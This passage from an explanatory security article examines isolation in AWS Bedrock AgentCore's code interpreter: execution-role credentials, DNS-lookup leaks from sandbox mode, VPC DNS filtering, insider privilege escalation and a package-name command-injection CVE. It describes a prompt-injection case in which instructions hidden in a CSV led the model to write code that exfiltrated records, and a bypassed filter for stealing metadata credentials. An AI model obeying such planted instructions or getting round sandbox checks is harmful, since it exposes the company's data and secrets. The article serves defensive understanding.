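| Sandbox | S3, for reading and writing data |
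| VPC | Whatever the customer's own private network in AWS allows |

A virtual private cloud (VPC) is a network inside AWS that one customer configures. In VPC mode, the code can use resources such as a company's internal databases. AWS's ready-made interpreter runs in sandbox mode, according to Classmethod's *I built a Code Interpreter environment using AgentCore Runtime*.

### How the code gets its credentials

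An execution role is a cloud identity with a list of permissions. The developer attaches one when creating the interpreter, and it works as follows:

1. When a session starts, AgentCore obtains temporary credentials for the role.
2. It makes them available inside the microVM through the metadata service, which answers at the cloud's metadata address.
3. The code asks for something from AWS, such as a file. AWS's Python library fetches the credentials from the metadata service and signs the request with them.
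4. The service that receives the request checks the role's permissions and either answers or refuses.

That last check concerns only the role, so its result is the same whether Ana asked for the file, the model requested it unprompted, or the model followed an instruction in a customer's hidden comment.

Zero to JupyterHub blocks students' servers from reaching the metadata address, but AgentCore deliberately provides it because the code needs credentials to use S3. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code in the microVM can read these credentials, whatever the network mode.

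The role is optional. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* notes that an interpreter without one has no credentials to expose, and recommends omitting the role when the code does not need AWS services.

### The same session with two different roles

Suppose Ana's company moves its sales assistant to AgentCore. The sales figures are in an S3 bucket, a named store for files, called `example-sales`. Ana asks which region earned least, and the model writes:

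```python
import boto3, pandas as pd
s3 = boto3.client("s3")
s3.download_file("example-sales", "2026/sales.csv", "sales.csv")
sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
print(sales.groupby("region")["revenue"].sum().idxmin())
```

There is no password in this code, because `boto3`, AWS's Python library, uses the role's credentials. A role for this job needs very few permissions. Adapted from AWS's own example, they could be:

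```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-sales/*"
}
```

The code may read and write files in one bucket, and nothing else.

The company might instead have used the default role from AWS's starter toolkit, a command-line program for getting an agent running quickly. BeyondTrust found that this role could read every S3 bucket in the customer's account and had full access to DynamoDB, a database service, and Secrets Manager, which stores passwords and keys for other systems.

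The table shows what each role would permit if the model followed an instruction in a `sales.csv` comment to gather whatever it could find.

| What the code tries to do | Narrow role | Starter role |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sales figures | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read salaries in another bucket | Refused | Allowed |
| Read customer records in DynamoDB | Refused | Allowed |
| Read a database password in Secrets Manager | Refused | Allowed |

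In both cases the microVM works as intended, and no other AWS customer is at risk. Ana's company has a small problem with the first role and possibly a disastrous one with the second.

Even with the narrow role, the code can overwrite the sales figures and read every region's files, even if Ana should see only her own region's. AWS advises developers to give an execution role no more permissions than the people who can use it have. If everyone in the company shares one sales assistant, its role should have no more permissions than the employee with the least access.

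#### Why a broad role ends up on an interpreter

BeyondTrust explains that developers can easily attach the wrong role because AWS lets several parts of AgentCore use the same one. The part that connects agents to outside tools may need to read stored passwords, but a code interpreter does not. Other published examples of AgentCore interpreters also used the starter role, so people who copied them got its permissions.

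Unit 42 adds that customers who trust the word "sandbox" often attach powerful roles they would never give an interpreter in public mode. It gives no figures, but the worry is reasonable because a developer who believes nothing can leave the session has less reason to limit what the code can read.

AWS tells customers not to use the toolkit's automatically created roles in production, and its security team told Unit 42 that they "should never be used" there. But the roles work by default, and many customers will come across them before reading the documentation.

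### Lookups that left sandbox mode

AWS originally promised that sandbox mode gave "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust found that ordinary connections failed, but code could still look up any domain name on the internet. The same kind of gap let Check Point get data out of ChatGPT's environment.

The researchers hid instructions in a CSV file like one an assistant might receive from a customer. The model wrote code that carried out those instructions, which gave the researchers control of the session. They listed the S3 buckets in an account they had set up for the test, then copied out made-up customer records, keys and financial figures. The narrow role in the example above would have limited them to the sales bucket.

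It took AWS seven and a half months to close the gap.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the lookups to AWS |
| 4 September | AWS reproduces the finding |
| 20 October | BeyondTrust sends a full demonstration, at AWS's request |
| 1 November | AWS deploys a fix |
| 17 November | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix and is working on a better one. On the same day, Unit 42 reports the lookups to AWS |
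| 23 December | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it will change the documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 15 April | AWS blocks the lookups |

AWS attributed the withdrawal of the first fix to "other factors", which it did not explain. In the meantime, it changed its description of sandbox mode to "limited external network access". It also sent BeyondTrust's researcher a $100 gift card.

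#### Were the lookups a flaw?

AWS said publicly that its services were operating as expected. It said sandbox mode was for workloads that use S3, and that a program has to look up S3's address before it can connect. It recommended VPC mode for customers who wanted complete isolation. BeyondTrust agrees that S3 access from sandbox mode was an important requirement for AWS's customers.

This explains why the code had to look up S3's address, but not why it could look up other domains. AWS's change in April blocked other names and left S3 working, so it was possible to allow only S3 lookups, although the withdrawn fix suggests that doing so was harder than it seems. AWS had also given the finding a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, which is "high" on the standard scale and hard to reconcile with calling the behaviour expected.

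The documentation change was still useful because it let customers make an informed choice. But it did not help a company that had read the old promise, attached a powerful role and had no reason to read the page again.

### Sandbox mode since April

Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested all three modes on 26 April. In sandbox mode, code could resolve the names of AWS services but not outside names. Of the four AWS services he tried, the code could connect only to S3. Sonrai Security, a cloud-security company, also found that lookups of outside names were blocked. Classmethod reports that code in the ready-made interpreter cannot install packages because it cannot look up the sites that host them.

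Gebala suggests that AWS had already tightened sandbox mode when Unit 42 published its findings on 7 April, and that Unit 42 might have been describing public mode. But BeyondTrust dates the fix to eight days after that publication, and its researchers saw the same behaviour in an interpreter they had explicitly set to sandbox mode.

According to Sonrai Security's *Global S3*, code in sandbox mode can still exchange data with any S3 bucket whose owner permits it, including an outsider's, and needs no execution role to do so. Sonrai describes this as intended behaviour, since AWS cannot know which buckets a customer's code legitimately needs.

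Gebala suggested narrowing the role to defend against leaks through S3. That would reduce what the code can steal, but the code doesn't need the role to send Ana's uploaded files to an outsider's bucket that accepts files from anyone. A company that needs to prevent this has to use VPC mode, where it can restrict S3 traffic to particular buckets.

Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* that perimeter controls are not enough for agents that run code. The remaining S3 route partly supports his argument. But blocking the lookups closed a real channel, and a network that permits only a few destinations is much harder to misuse than an open one.

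### VPC mode needs its own lookup filter

AWS recommends VPC mode for complete isolation. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*, the interpreter has no internet access by default in this mode. The customer must still decide which internal systems it can use, by setting firewall rules called security groups.

Those rules did not stop the DNS lookups in Gebala's test. He put an interpreter in a private network with no route to the internet. Connections to outside sites timed out, but the code could still look up google.com. AWS supplies each private network with a DNS server that forwards lookups of outside names even when the network has no internet access.

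He then added Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, an AWS service that filters DNS lookups, and allowed only names belonging to AWS. The same code in the same network could still look up AWS's names but not google.com. The basic filter is cheap, at $0.60 per million lookups.

One engineer ran this test in one region, and he did not try to send data out through the lookups. But the before-and-after comparison is convincing, and it agrees with AWS's statement to Unit 42 that customers in VPC mode can add this filter to prevent leaks through lookups. VPC mode without the filter is therefore less protected against these leaks than sandbox mode has been since April.

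Automatic checks can miss this. AWS offers a compliance rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, that fails any custom interpreter in public or sandbox mode. It checks only the mode, so an interpreter in VPC mode passes even if nothing filters its DNS lookups. Gebala's audit script misses the ready-made interpreter because AWS leaves it out of the list of a customer's interpreters.

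### Using the role without escaping

Unlike the outside attacker considered so far, someone inside the company may not need to find a way to get data out of the session, because an interpreter returns its output to whoever sent the code.

Suppose the finance team has an interpreter whose role can read salaries. Marco, another employee, has no permission to read salaries, but he can send code to any interpreter in the company's AWS account. Whatever the network mode, he could have the finance interpreter run a few lines of Python that open the salary file and print its contents. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* warned about this kind of privilege escalation in 2025.

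Marco could also copy the credentials. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* showed that code in sandbox mode could read them from the metadata service. AgentCore rejected code containing certain text associated with that service, but Sonrai found the filter trivial to bypass. Outside the sandbox, the credentials worked with AWS services that the sandbox could not connect to. In the earlier example, sandbox mode may stop the code from opening Secrets Manager directly, but Marco could use the starter role's copied credentials to open it from any computer until they expired.

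The company might not notice the attack. According to Sonrai, AWS's audit log does not record who sends code to an interpreter unless the customer turns on that logging. The log records some of what a thief does with the credentials, but under the interpreter's name, so if the thief read a file from S3, it would look like the interpreter's ordinary work.

AWS told Sonrai that reading the credentials was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for giving the role suitable permissions. This is a stronger defence than the one it made of the lookups, because code that is allowed to use a role needs some form of access to it, and filtering the text of programs would not have hidden the credentials. In response, AWS also published the guide to credentials quoted above, which states the risk plainly.

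Amazon could have chosen a different design. OpenAI, for example, keeps a developer's keys outside the container, and Sonrai suggests that customers build something similar. If an agent needs the same few operations repeatedly, the developer can write a small fixed function for each and let the agent call only those. The functions hold the permissions, and the model's code never receives them. This is less flexible, because the model can no longer write new database queries.

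#### Session tokens for the metadata service

Unit 42 found that AgentCore's metadata service returned credentials in response to a single simple request. A newer version requires the program to obtain a session token first. This requirement helps protect AgentCore Runtime, where the developer's own application runs and outsiders are not supposed to run code. If an outsider tricks that application into fetching an address of their choice, the token requirement usually prevents them from getting the credentials.

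Since 14 February 2026, AWS has required the newer version for all newly deployed agents, and for new interpreters in accounts that had not used these services before. Unit 42 acknowledges that the change does little to protect the interpreter, because code that can make any request can also request a token.

#### Agents that can use every interpreter

An agent can be in Marco's position too. In its second article, Unit 42 found that the role the starter toolkit creates for an agent allowed the agent to send code to every interpreter in the account. Each interpreter acts with its own role, so an agent meant only to answer questions about opening hours could read salaries through the finance team's interpreter. Anyone who took control of that agent would gain the permissions of the most powerful interpreter in the account.

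The same role let an agent read other agents' stored conversations and download the software packages they ran from. Unit 42 called the combination "Agent God Mode", which slightly overstates the access, since it is limited to one customer's account. That limit may not help much if a company keeps everything in one account.

Sonrai recommends an organisation-wide rule that allows only named agents to use an interpreter. The rule is worth having even where every role has narrow permissions, because people seldom need to send code to an interpreter directly except when testing it.

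### CVE-2026-16796: package names that ran commands

In July 2026 AWS disclosed a flaw in the Python library that developers use to connect their applications to AgentCore. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) explains that the library's `install_packages()` method, which adds Python packages to a session, did not properly check package names, so a specially written name could run commands in the session. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw "high" under two versions of the standard severity scale, with scores of 8.4 and 7.3.

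The flaw, which lets someone run commands in the sandbox, matters when the developer wrote the code and lets someone else choose only the packages. That person should be able to add a charting library, for example, but not use the interpreter's role to read a bucket. If an application already lets users or the model run any Python, the flaw adds almost nothing.

The network mode can make the theft of data or credentials worse. Code in the ready-made sandbox cannot download packages from the usual sites, so applications that install them will often use public mode, where code can send what it steals anywhere on the internet.

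The method had an earlier flaw of the same kind. Debian's *CVE-2026-12530* lists it as affecting versions from 1.1.3 until AWS fixed it in 1.6.1, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) dates the entry to June. The July flaw affects every version before 1.18.1, so a developer who installed only the earlier fix is still exposed.

AWS advises anyone who cannot upgrade not to pass untrusted names, including model-generated ones, to the method. AWS repaired the lookups centrally, but the library runs in the customer's own application, so each developer has to install the new version.
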